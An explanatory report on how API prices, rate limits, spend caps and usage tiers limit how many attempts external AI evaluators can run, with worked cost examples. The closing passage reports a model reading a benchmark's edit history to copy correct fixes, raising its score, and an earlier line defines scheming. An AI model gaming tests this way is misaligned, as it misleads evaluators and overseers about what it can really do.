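# How API prices, rate limits and token quotas limit what outside evaluators can test

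## What limits how many times an outside tester can run a model?

External evaluators test large AI models but don't work for the companies that build them. They include non-profits, university groups, benchmarking firms and government institutes. Most of them use a model much as a paying customer does, by sending requests through an API (application programming interface) to the provider's machines, which run the model and send back text. The provider charges for that text, limits how fast a customer can receive it, and usually caps how much a customer can spend in a month. These terms determine how many times a tester can run a model and how long each run can last, and therefore how much of the model's ability a test can show.

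### Tokens, attempts and budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Providers bill by the token, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that they often charge different prices for input (what the tester sends) and output (what the model writes). Many recent models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill these reasoning tokens as output even when the user never sees them.

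An attempt is one independent try by a model at one task, from the first prompt to the final answer. An attempt at a multiple-choice question may take a single request and a few hundred tokens. Agent tasks, in which the model uses a computer to get something done, are much longer. To find and fix a bug in a large program, the model repeatedly issues a command and reads the result, possibly over hundreds of requests. Many of those requests resend the whole conversation so far.

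An agent that gets stuck can keep using tokens for a long time, so testers set a token budget, which is the most tokens one attempt may use before they stop it. The sampling budget is the total for the whole evaluation, covering all the attempts the tester can afford and all the tokens in them. With a fixed sum of money, the tester can afford roughly half as many attempts if each one runs twice as long.

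The cost of testing varies widely. *TriEval* (2026), a small pipeline that scores models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, cost under $2 in API fees across three experiments. A hosting service provided the open models for free, so the experiments paid only for Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model that graded the answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is an average of less than $2 an attempt, though the cost of running a single benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports a cost of about $160,000 at list prices for one group of results. Much of that was spent on models other than the one under test,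 which wrote the test scenarios and gave feedback on them, and on a separate round of judging that cost about as much again. The cost of an attempt therefore has to include setting it up and grading it.

### Why one attempt is rarely enough

Two runs of the same model on the same task usually produce different transcripts, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. On a long task, a small early difference can grow. For example, one attempt might open the right file in the first minute, while another uses its whole token budget working in the wrong one.

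Now take a task that a model solves once in 20 tries. A tester who runs it once will most likely record a failure, and may conclude that the model can't do it. Evaluators account for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a tester who runs it ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts.

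Whether one success in 59 matters depends on who is asking. Somebody worried about hackers, who can retry all night, should care about it a lot. A company that wants to hand its customer service to an agent needs to know something else, namely how often *all* k attempts succeed. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times out of eight, as *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports. (If every task had the same 60% chance, eight successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. So the agent is presumably solving some tasks nearly every time and others only now and then, and a single run can't tell the tester which are which.)

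Elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, also uses tokens. Testers try other prompts, give the model better tools, fix trivial problems that made it fail, and run it again, all before the attempts that count.

### Who the external evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer. Most of its income comes from donations, and it accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Epoch AI, another research non-profit, also depends mainly on donors. Its *Funders* page lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 for its compute budget, and paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. ARC Prize, also a non-profit, sets the ARC-AGI puzzles and scores new models on problems it keeps private.

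Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) and cited fast-growing demand for its evaluations. It gets much of its access by working with developers, and says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index of nine evaluations and measures the performance an API customer would get. It earns its money from business subscriptions and private benchmarking for AI companies, according to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of a podcast interview with its founders.

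Academic groups are mostly ordinary customers with small research budgets. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares that amount to a graduate student's annual travel budget.

At least one government has more to spend. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release, according to its *About* page. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), has a role in the US framework for testing models before deployment. Its budget is $10 million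 a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Even the British institute can't buy its way to a model that a developer won't share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. (Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.)

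### Price, rate and quota

Once a tester has access to a model, three limits apply: the price of each attempt, the rate at which attempts may run, and the quota on how much the tester may spend or leave waiting in a queue over a period. These limits have different remedies. A grant, for example, doesn't raise a rate limit. People tend to confuse the three because any of them can stop a tester from running more attempts.

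Price is one limit, and providers offer two common ways to reduce it. Prompt caching lets a tester resend text the model has already processed for a fraction of the normal input price, which helps a lot with agents that keep resending their history. Batch processing gives a discount on requests that don't need an immediate answer.

A rate limit caps requests per minute (RPM) or tokens per minute (TPM). Some providers count input and output tokens separately, and some add daily limits. Whichever limit a customer reaches first applies. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Sending 20 requests of 100 tokens each uses up the minute's requests, even though they total only 2,000 tokens. The limits cover a whole organisation, so ten researchers at one institute share them. OpenAI says it sets them to prevent abuse, share capacity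 fairly and keep its servers from overloading.

When a tester goes over the limit, the API returns an error and the program must wait and retry. Often this only delays the test. But if an agent is in the middle of an interactive task, its session may expire during the wait, and poorly written scoring code can count an error or an empty reply as a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instabilities at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. Epoch ran one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 providers on the same science questions, and its score ranged from around 80% to below 40%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* lists rate limits, truncated responses and token limits lower than the provider advertised among the causes of such errors.

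Quotas apply over longer periods than rate limits. A monthly spend cap is the most a provider lets a customer spend in a calendar month, and it is separate from any limit customers set for themselves. Providers sort customers into usage tiers, which determine both their rate limits and their spend caps. At OpenAI in November 2026, the caps ranged from $100 a month for free accounts to $200,000 in the top tier. Batch jobs have a separate quota. OpenAI limits how many input tokens a customer can have waiting in the queue, and a job's tokens stop counting when it finishes.

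Some testers get elevated access, meaning better terms than an ordinary customer, such as free credits, higher limits, earlier access or fewer restrictions. This can remove one limit while leaving another in place. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) explained that it had "no natural token spend ceiling" because it wasn't paying for its tokens. But METR also wrote that its staff were so used to rate-limit and other API errors in large tests of unreleased models that these no longer stood out, though many were spurious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "crushingly low rate limits" among evaluators' practical obstacles, along with a shortage of time.

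Providers also decide which customers can use which models, and they train models or add filters to refuse certain requests. These restrictions are different from limits on how many times a tester can run a model. OpenAI tells customers that model access and rate limits are separate, so reaching a higher tier doesn't unlock every model. A tester with unlimited free tokens might still get a refusal to every question about malware, which is a serious problem for safety testing.

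### How to count the attempts

The three limits fit into one formula:

Attempts possible = the smallest of B/c, S×m/c and R×T/t

The price term is B/c, where B is the tester's budget and c is the cost of an attempt. In the quota term, S is the monthly spend cap and m is the number of months available. In the rate term, R is the number of tokens allowed per minute, T is the minutes of access, and t is the number of tokens each attempt uses.

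Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens and costs $10. The tester has $5,000, a spending cap of $10,000 a month, a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, and one week (about 10,000 minutes) within a single calendar month. The table starts with these conditions, then changes one thing at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Situation | B/c | S×m/c | R×T/t | Attempts possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
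| The tester has $5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 (price binds) |
| A grant brings the money to $50,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 (quota binds) |
| The provider raises the cap to $40,000 a month | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (rate binds) |
| The access window shrinks to 1,000 minutes | 5,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 200 (rate binds) |

Ten times the money bought only twice as many attempts because the spend cap limited them. In the last row, the tester has a large budget and a generous cap but less than 17 hours with the model, and ends up with fewer attempts than at the start, enough for four at each task in a set of 50.

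Testers will get somewhat less than the formula allows. It leaves out the limit on requests per minute, which an agent making many short calls may reach first. It also assumes that traffic runs at the token limit for every minute of access, which no tester achieves. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit. For each request, it counts either the maximum answer length the request permits or its own estimate of the request's tokens, whichever is larger. Allowing for a long answer therefore slows testing, even if the answer turns out to be short.

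A funder or provider sets most of the variables in the formula, but the tester chooses the token budget, which affects all three terms. If attempts use twice as many tokens, t doubles and c roughly doubles, so the tester gets about half as many attempts, whichever limit is reached first.

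## How do prices, rate limits and usage tiers work, and which binds first?

Over a month of testing, a tester will nearly always run out of money or reach the provider's spend cap before the rate limit matters. Rate limits matter more when access is short, when many attempts must run at once, or when the account is new. The providers' published terms show why, though they change quickly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI replaced its five paid usage tiers with three, and in November it cut the price of its best model.

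### What a token costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists prices for prompt caching: $12.50 per million tokens to store text for reuse (a cache write), charged instead of the normal input price, and $1 per million to read it back.

Caching works only on the beginning of a prompt. An agent's tenth request normally starts with the whole of its ninth, followed by the result of the latest command. If that beginning is identical, OpenAI reuses its earlier work and processes only the new part. If something near the start has changed, even a timestamp, the model processes everything after the change again. OpenAI calculates that at these rates, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once without caching. Stored text lasts at least 30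 minutes, or 12 hours for twice the write price. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent got more than 90% of its input tokens from the cache. Agents that summarise their history to keep it short lose some of this saving, because the summary replaces the stored text.

Long prompts cost more per token. If a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by 50% for the entire request. An uncached prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. The model accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, so a tester who lets an agent's history grow past the threshold pays the higher rate on every request from then on.

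On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with input and output prices 20% lower, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. The price of cached reads fell by 60%. Sol is the company's cheaper model for everyday work. These are OpenAI's standard prices as of 21 November:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
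| Input | $10.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Cache write (30 minutes) | $12.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| Output | $50.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 |

Some safety testers will pay more than this. GPT-6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, costs $20 for input and $100 for output.

Testers can't tell from a price list what an attempt will cost, because models differ in how many tokens they use. The average cost of a task on Artificial Analysis' index was $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra and $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). That is a fall of 36%, compared with a 20% cut in the main prices. Mynavi News also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launched at a lower price per token than GPT-6 Astra.

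OpenAI claims a much bigger gap with Anthropic. It says GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 5% as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh", which is below Astra's maximum. Higher settings generally use more tokens, so part of the gap may come from the settings.

### Usage tiers and monthly caps

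The table gives the monthly spend cap for each usage tier at OpenAI on 24 November 2026, at Anthropic on 25 November, and at Google in late July.

| Provider and tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in credit purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in credit purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in credit purchases | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | usage history and account standing | $500 |
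| Anthropic Build | usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | usage history and account standing | $200,000 |
| Google Tier 1 | a linked billing account | $250 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Anthropic also has an Evaluation tier, where new customers may start with limits below the standard ones, and a Custom tier with no monthly cap, which large customers can negotiate.

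OpenAI's tiers are the easiest to climb, and they recently became easier. On 26 September, OpenAI still had five numbered tiers, and a customer had to pay $1,000 to reach the $200,000 cap. A customer who has paid $100 can now spend $5,000 a month, up from $1,000 then.

A customer who pays in advance should never reach OpenAI's two lower monthly spending caps. To spend $500 in a month on Build, they would first have to buy $500 of credit, and that purchase would move them up to Grow. The lower caps matter only to someone spending credit they didn't buy, which might include a researcher with a donated balance if OpenAI doesn't count gifts as purchases.

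At the other two companies, Google and Anthropic, a customer can't raise its limits through payment alone. A non-profit that opens its first Google account with a $50,000 grant can spend only $2,000 a month until 30 days after its first payment. Anthropic publishes no thresholds, so a new customer can't predict when it will move up a tier, although it can ask for a higher limit. An old account is therefore valuable to a tester who wants to publish results within a week of a model's release.

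Google introduced its tier caps in March 2026. Each cap covers a customer's entire billing account (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*), while Google's rate limits apply to each project separately. An institute with four projects on one billing account therefore has four sets of rate limits but one cap.

An Anthropic customer that reaches its monthly cap loses API access until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner. Because of this reset date, a tester who starts on the 28th can use two months' allowance within a week.

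### How the rate limits work

OpenAI sets one limit on tokens per minute, while Anthropic has separate limits for input and output. In late November the limits in millions of tokens per minute were:

| Tier | Astra at OpenAI: all tokens | Claude Opus 5.5: input / output | Claude Fable 5.x: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build, Anthropic Start | 1 | 2 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| OpenAI Launch, Anthropic Build | 4 | 5 / 1 | 1.5 / 0.3 |
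| OpenAI Grow, Anthropic Scale | 40 | 10 / 2 | 4 / 0.8 |

Google shows each model's rate limits only in the customer's own AI Studio dashboard. It says the limits aren't guaranteed and are tighter for preview models. A tester therefore has to open an account before planning a large test of a Gemini model.

These limits used to be much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). Start, the lowest standard tier, now has the same limits on Opus 5.5.

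Anthropic also leaves cached reads out of its input limit, while OpenAI counts cached tokens in full. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. This difference hardly affects a tester who sends short, unrelated questions, but it has a large effect on one who runs agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count answer length differently. OpenAI may count the longest answer a request permits. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens, and if a tester on Build leaves the maximum at that figure, seven requests use up most of the minute's million tokens. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens and short prompts, the same limit allows 250 requests. Anthropic counts only the tokens the model writes, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any of the tester's limit.

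Limits on requests per minute seldom bind first. OpenAI allows 5,000 requests a minute on Build, so a tester reaches that limit before the token limit only if the average request counts for fewer than 200 tokens. On Grow, which allows 15,000 requests a minute, the threshold is about 2,700 tokens.

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket. The bucket holds an allowance that refills continuously, and each request takes some out. If there isn't enough left, the API refuses the request. The output allowance for Fable models on Start refills at about 1,700 tokens a second, so a program that has used it all can resume gradually instead of waiting for the next minute. But bursts of requests can still cause errors. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, and 50 agents that all start in the same second would then get errors despite staying below 60.

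OpenAI has a separate rule of thumb for bursts. Once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute (the exact threshold varies by model), it should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer that speeds up faster can get errors even when it is well within both of its limits. On Grow, going from 1 million tokens a minute to 40 million at that pace takes two and a half hours. In that time the customer can process about 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 6 billion at the full rate.

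A refused request normally returns error code 429, often with the number of seconds to wait. The same code can also mean that the customer has used up the month's allowance. Anthropic returns it at the spend cap, and OpenAI returns it when customers reach a hard limit they set themselves. Retrying doesn't help in either case, but a badly written test program could keep retrying until the end of the month. Anthropic labels its spend-cap errors separately and gives no waiting time, so programmers can distinguish them from ordinary rate-limit errors.

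Some models share a rate limit. Anthropic applies one limit to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 combined, so a tester who runs all four at once to see how the model has changed gets a quarter of the rate for each. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have separate limits. OpenAI also has shared limits for some model families, which it lists in the customer's account settings.

### Which limit comes first

The time it takes to reach a monthly cap at full speed is

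minutes to the cap = S / (R × p)

where S is the spend cap, R is the rate limit in millions of tokens per minute, and p is the average price per million tokens. For uncached input on GPT-6 Astra, p is $10. A customer on Build spends $10 a minute at full speed and reaches its $500 cap in 50 minutes. On Launch it spends $40 a minute and has 125 minutes. On Grow it spends $400 a minute and has 500 minutes, a little over eight hours (or about ten, if it speeds up at the pace OpenAI recommends).

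The rate limit would bind first over a 30-day month (43,200 minutes) only if tokens were far cheaper than they ever are on Astra. The cheapest possible traffic, consisting only of cached reads on GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $0.40 per million tokens. If the newer model has the same rate limits, even that traffic, sent at the maximum rate, would reach the Grow cap in less than nine days.

Most testers run out of money before they get near Grow's monthly cap of $200,000. The entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000, a fifth of that cap. A university group with $5,000 can move to Grow by spending its first $500 on API credit, and after that neither the cap nor the rate limit has much effect on it. On Anthropic's and Google's lower tiers, however, a tester with money can be stuck under a cap of $1,000 or $2,000 while waiting to move up.

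### A worked example with an agent

Agents mix all four kinds of token, for reasons the next section explains. Take a long attempt on GPT-6 Astra with 45 million tokens of cached reads, 4 million of cache writes and 1 million of output:

- cached reads: 45 × $1 = $45
- cache writes: 4 × $12.50 = $50
- output: 1 × $50 = $50

The total is $145. OpenAI counts cached tokens toward the rate limit, so the attempt uses 50 million tokens of that limit and takes at least 50 minutes on Build, however fast the model is.

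| Tier | Attempts within the monthly cap | Attempts within the rate limit over 30 days | Shortest time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 864 | 2.5 hours |
| Launch | 34 | 3,456 | 7 hours |
| Grow | 1,379 | 34,560 | 29 hours |

On every tier the cap comes first, by a factor of 25 or more. (As before, a customer who buys its own credit would move up from Build before its third attempt.)

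These figures assume that every request stays below 272,000 input tokens, the tester uses only one model, and nothing fails. If every request went above that threshold, the attempt would cost $265. The figures also assume that OpenAI counts each request toward the rate limit at its real size. If the attempt consists of 500 requests with about 98,000 input tokens each, a tester who left the maximum answer at 128,000 tokens would use 64 million tokens of the rate limit, not 50 million. OpenAI also charges extra for tools, at $10 for 1,000 web searches and between 3 cents and $1.92 for 20 minutes of a hosted container (a small virtual computer for the agent), depending on its memory.

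The assumption about caching matters most. If the agent used no cached tokens, its 49 million input tokens would cost $10 per million and the attempt would cost $540 in total, more than the monthly cap on Build. A tester whose software prevents caching by putting the current time at the top of every prompt could pay nearly four times as much for the same attempt as one whose prompts are cached.

The original attempt costs 32% less on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, at $98, because cached reads make up most of the attempt's tokens and their price fell the most. A tester with $5,000 could run 51 attempts, up from 34.

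With the same token counts, a Claude Fable model would finish the attempt in 10 minutes on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, compared with 50 minutes on OpenAI's lowest paid tier. Only the 4 million written tokens count as input on Anthropic's tier, and they take 8 minutes at 500,000 a minute. Output is the tighter limit, because the million output tokens take 10 minutes at 100,000 a minute. At the top tiers, the attempt takes 75 seconds with either company.

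### When the rate limit does come first

No real attempt of this size finishes in 75 seconds, because a model writes one token at a time. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a million output tokens take about five and a half hours. For attempts this long, the rate limit mainly determines how many can run at once. Each would use about 150,000 tokens a minute, so a tester could run 6 at once on Build, 26 on Launch and 266 on Grow.

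When access is short, the rate limit can bind before the monthly cap. On Grow, a tester needs at least 29 hours to use up the cap on $145 attempts. In 1,000 minutes (just under 17 hours), the rate limit allows at most 800 attempts, or about 710 if the tester speeds up at the recommended pace, while the cap allows 1,379. But 710 attempts cost $103,000, so this affects only testers with a very large budget or free tokens.

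Testers can also pay for speed. OpenAI's Fast mode doubles the token prices, and its Ultrafast mode triples them on GPT-6.2 Astra. From March 2027, Ultrafast will cost six times the standard price, which would raise the cost of the $98 attempt to $588.

Until September 2025, a new customer on OpenAI's lowest paid tier could use only 30,000 tokens a minute with GPT-5, as Willison recorded. An attempt of 50 million tokens would have taken 28 hours at that rate, and any single prompt longer than 30,000 tokens would have exceeded the limit. OpenAI then raised the limit to 500,000, and in early September 2026 it set the same limit for GPT-6 Astra on that tier. The attempt would have taken at least 100 minutes with Astra, but the customer would have reached the tier's $100 monthly cap before finishing it.

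Google also limits how fast customers can spend. It allows $10 in any ten minutes on Tier 1 and $200 on Tiers 2 and 3, though it may not apply this limit to every account. An attempt that cost $145 would take nearly two and a half hours on Tier 1. On Tier 2, a customer could reach the $2,000 cap in 100 minutes. Tier 3 raises the cap to at least $20,000 but has the same ten-minute limit as Tier 2, so spending $20,000 would take about 17 hours.

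### Discounts for testers who can wait

OpenAI charges half price for batch processing. For GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, a customer could have 3 million input tokens waiting in the batch queue on the Build tier, 200 million on Launch and 15 billion on Grow. Google also counts the tokens in its queue. Anthropic counts requests, whatever their length, and allows between 200,000 and 500,000 in the queue across all models.

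Batches suit tests made up of separate questions. For example, if a test has 1,000 science questions of 500 tokens each, and GPT-6 Astra writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each one, the test costs $505 at the standard price and $252.50 as a batch. The tester could therefore ask every question twice in batches for $505. The questions total half a million input tokens, which fits easily into the smallest queue, so the tester can submit the whole test in the evening.

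An agent can't work this way, because it has to see the result of each step before choosing the next. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. An agent that makes 500 requests and waits the full eight hours for each would need 167 days. With the two-hour option, it would still need up to six weeks. Running many agents at once doesn't shorten this, since each has to wait at every step. These slower requests also count towards the batch queue, according to OpenAI's terms of 27 November.

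An agent that waits can also lose its caching discount, which is worth more than the 40% discount. On GPT-6.2 Astra, rereading 100,000 tokens of history from the cache costs 4 cents. If the cached text expires during the wait, rereading it costs 80 cents at the normal input price, or 48 cents with the 40% discount. The tester can avoid this by paying double to store the text for 12 hours.

Flex, another OpenAI service, suited agents better. It answered requests individually at half price in exchange for slower responses, which cut the price of the $145 attempt to $72.50. OpenAI is now winding Flex down and won't add it to new models. A tester who switches from running agents on GPT-6 Astra through Flex to GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price will pay $98 for the same number of tokens, which is 35% more, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has lower list prices than GPT-6 Astra.

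## Why does it cost so much more to test reasoning models and agents?

The agent in the last section's example sent 500 requests, wrote a million tokens and reread 45 million in one attempt at one task. A model that just answers a question may write a few hundred tokens. Most of the difference is because reasoning models write thousands of tokens that the tester never sees, and agents send their history back to the model at every step.

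### Reasoning tokens

Providers bill reasoning tokens at the output price, which at OpenAI is five times the input price. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a 300-token answer costs 1.5 cents by itself, and 16.5 cents if the model reasons for 3,000 tokens first.

*Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, compares what Artificial Analysis spent in 2025 to run seven benchmarks on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and on GPT-4o, which answers without separate reasoning. o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o generated about 5.5 million and cost $109. o1 used eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much because each token was also more expensive. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning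 models, an average of more than $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of less than $30 each.

When the price per token and the number of tokens both rise, the increases multiply. In an extreme case reported in The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*, Google's Flash 2.5 used 17 times as many tokens as Flash 2.0, and each output token cost nearly nine times as much.

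Customers can usually set how much a model reasons by choosing an effort level, such as low, high or max. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an average task on its index cost $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra at low effort and $3.26 at max. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's top score but cost $7.63 per task, and it wrote 78,000 output tokens per task compared with Astra's 27,000.

At Astra's prices, 27,000 output tokens account for $1.35 of the $3.26. The remaining $1.91 or so must have been spent on input, mostly because several tests in the index use agents.

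These averages are not directly comparable with the $2,767 for o1. Artificial Analysis introduced per-task costs in June 2026, dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, and it changes the tasks from one version to the next. In September it was partway through moving to version 5, which may explain why the figure for GPT-6 Astra had risen to $6.24 by November.

### Token counts that testers can't check

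Providers usually hide a model's reasoning and show at most a summary. The API reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, such as 2,624 in an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), but testers can't check this number by counting the tokens because they don't receive the full reasoning text.

Providers hide the full reasoning because a competitor could use it to train a similar model and an attacker could use it to get around safety measures. But this means testers can't check the token counts they are billed for. They also rely on each provider's count in the test itself, such as when they stop every attempt at a million tokens or compare two models at equal token use.

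*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls adding hidden tokens to raise a bill "token inflation". The equivalent in agent services is "call inflation", in which a provider that runs the agent on its own machines bills for unnecessary hidden calls. Researchers have since proposed several ways to check the counts.

In the *CoIn* method, the provider computes a numerical fingerprint of each reasoning token, combines them into a single value and gives that value to an outside auditor. The auditor then asks for a random sample of fingerprints and checks them against the value, which reveals any in the sample that the provider has since changed. Small trained models then estimate whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the answer, in case the provider has padded it with unrelated text. In the best case, Sun, Wang and colleagues detected 94.7% of inflated token counts.

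*Predictive Auditing* describes a method that uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags token counts far from that estimate.

Neither method can guarantee an accurate bill. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three auditing methods, including these two, and showed that a dishonest provider could overstate its token counts and still pass. All three methods rely on evidence that the provider supplies. The researchers argue that a reliable check needs evidence from outside the provider's control, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation or a rerun of the request by a third party. Their experiments don't show that any provider overstates its counts.

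Even with an honest token count, customers can't tell whether they needed so much reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compares reasoning to what economists call a credence good, a service whose value the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. After a repair, a car owner knows that the car works, but not whether the mechanic had to replace so many parts.

### Why an agent's input grows so fast

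Agents resend their history because the model normally sees only what is in the current request. Each step therefore makes the next request longer.

Suppose the opening prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each step adds another 1,000, of which the model writes 200 and the computer returns 800. The first request has 1,000 input tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000. After n steps, the total is

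input tokens = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

For large n, the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. The table shows the cost on GPT-6 Astra, including the 200 output tokens per step but not reasoning tokens.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.65 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 5.05 million | $51.50 | $7.20 |
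| 200 | 20.1 million | $203.00 | $24.40 |

Caching makes rereading much cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. Even with caching, going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the cost by 3.4.

If the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens at each step, and the program doesn't send them back, 100 steps with caching cost $12.20 instead of $7.20. If the higher effort also leads the agent to take 200 steps, the attempt costs $34.40, nearly five times the original $7.20.

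Agents can limit this growth by compaction, which replaces the history with a short summary when it gets too long. Suppose the agent in the table summarises its history in 2,000 tokens whenever it passes 20,000. Over 200 steps it would send about 2.4 million input tokens, including the requests that produce the summaries, instead of 20.1 million. No request gets much longer than 20,000 tokens, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. But a summary may leave out something the agent needs later. If the agent then fails, the tester may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

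Very long attempts need compaction anyway. Over 500 requests, the $145 attempt in the last section added 4 million tokens of new text, more than four times what GPT-6 Astra can accept in one prompt. Its average request had only 98,000 input tokens. An agent could keep to that average by compacting its history each time it reached about 200,000 tokens, or around 20 times in all.

Real coding agents show the same pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that input accounts for most of their cost, even with caching. It also reports that a few attempts use far more tokens than the rest, and that models predict their own token use poorly. A tester who budgets from a few trial runs can easily miss the expensive attempts. This problem is probably worse on hard tasks, because earlier work cited by Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that failed attempts tend to cost more than successful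 ones.

### What extra effort buys

Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models from 2026 at different effort settings on four benchmarks. To separate the cost of effort from the difficulty of the tasks, they compared costs on tasks that a model had solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as its reasoning effort increased. The model wrote more at each step and took more steps, 28.4 on average instead of 14.7. Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which was nearly half the increase in total cost.

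Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, made an average of 21.5 requests per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low reasoning effort. It cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning, because the cost of rereading the longer history exceeded the savings on reasoning tokens.

GPT-5.6 Sol used some of the extra effort to check its work and some to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each program's edit history, which can contain the correct fix. The model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the "xhigh" setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A tester who paid for xhigh on the original benchmark would have got a higher score partly because the model copied more answers.

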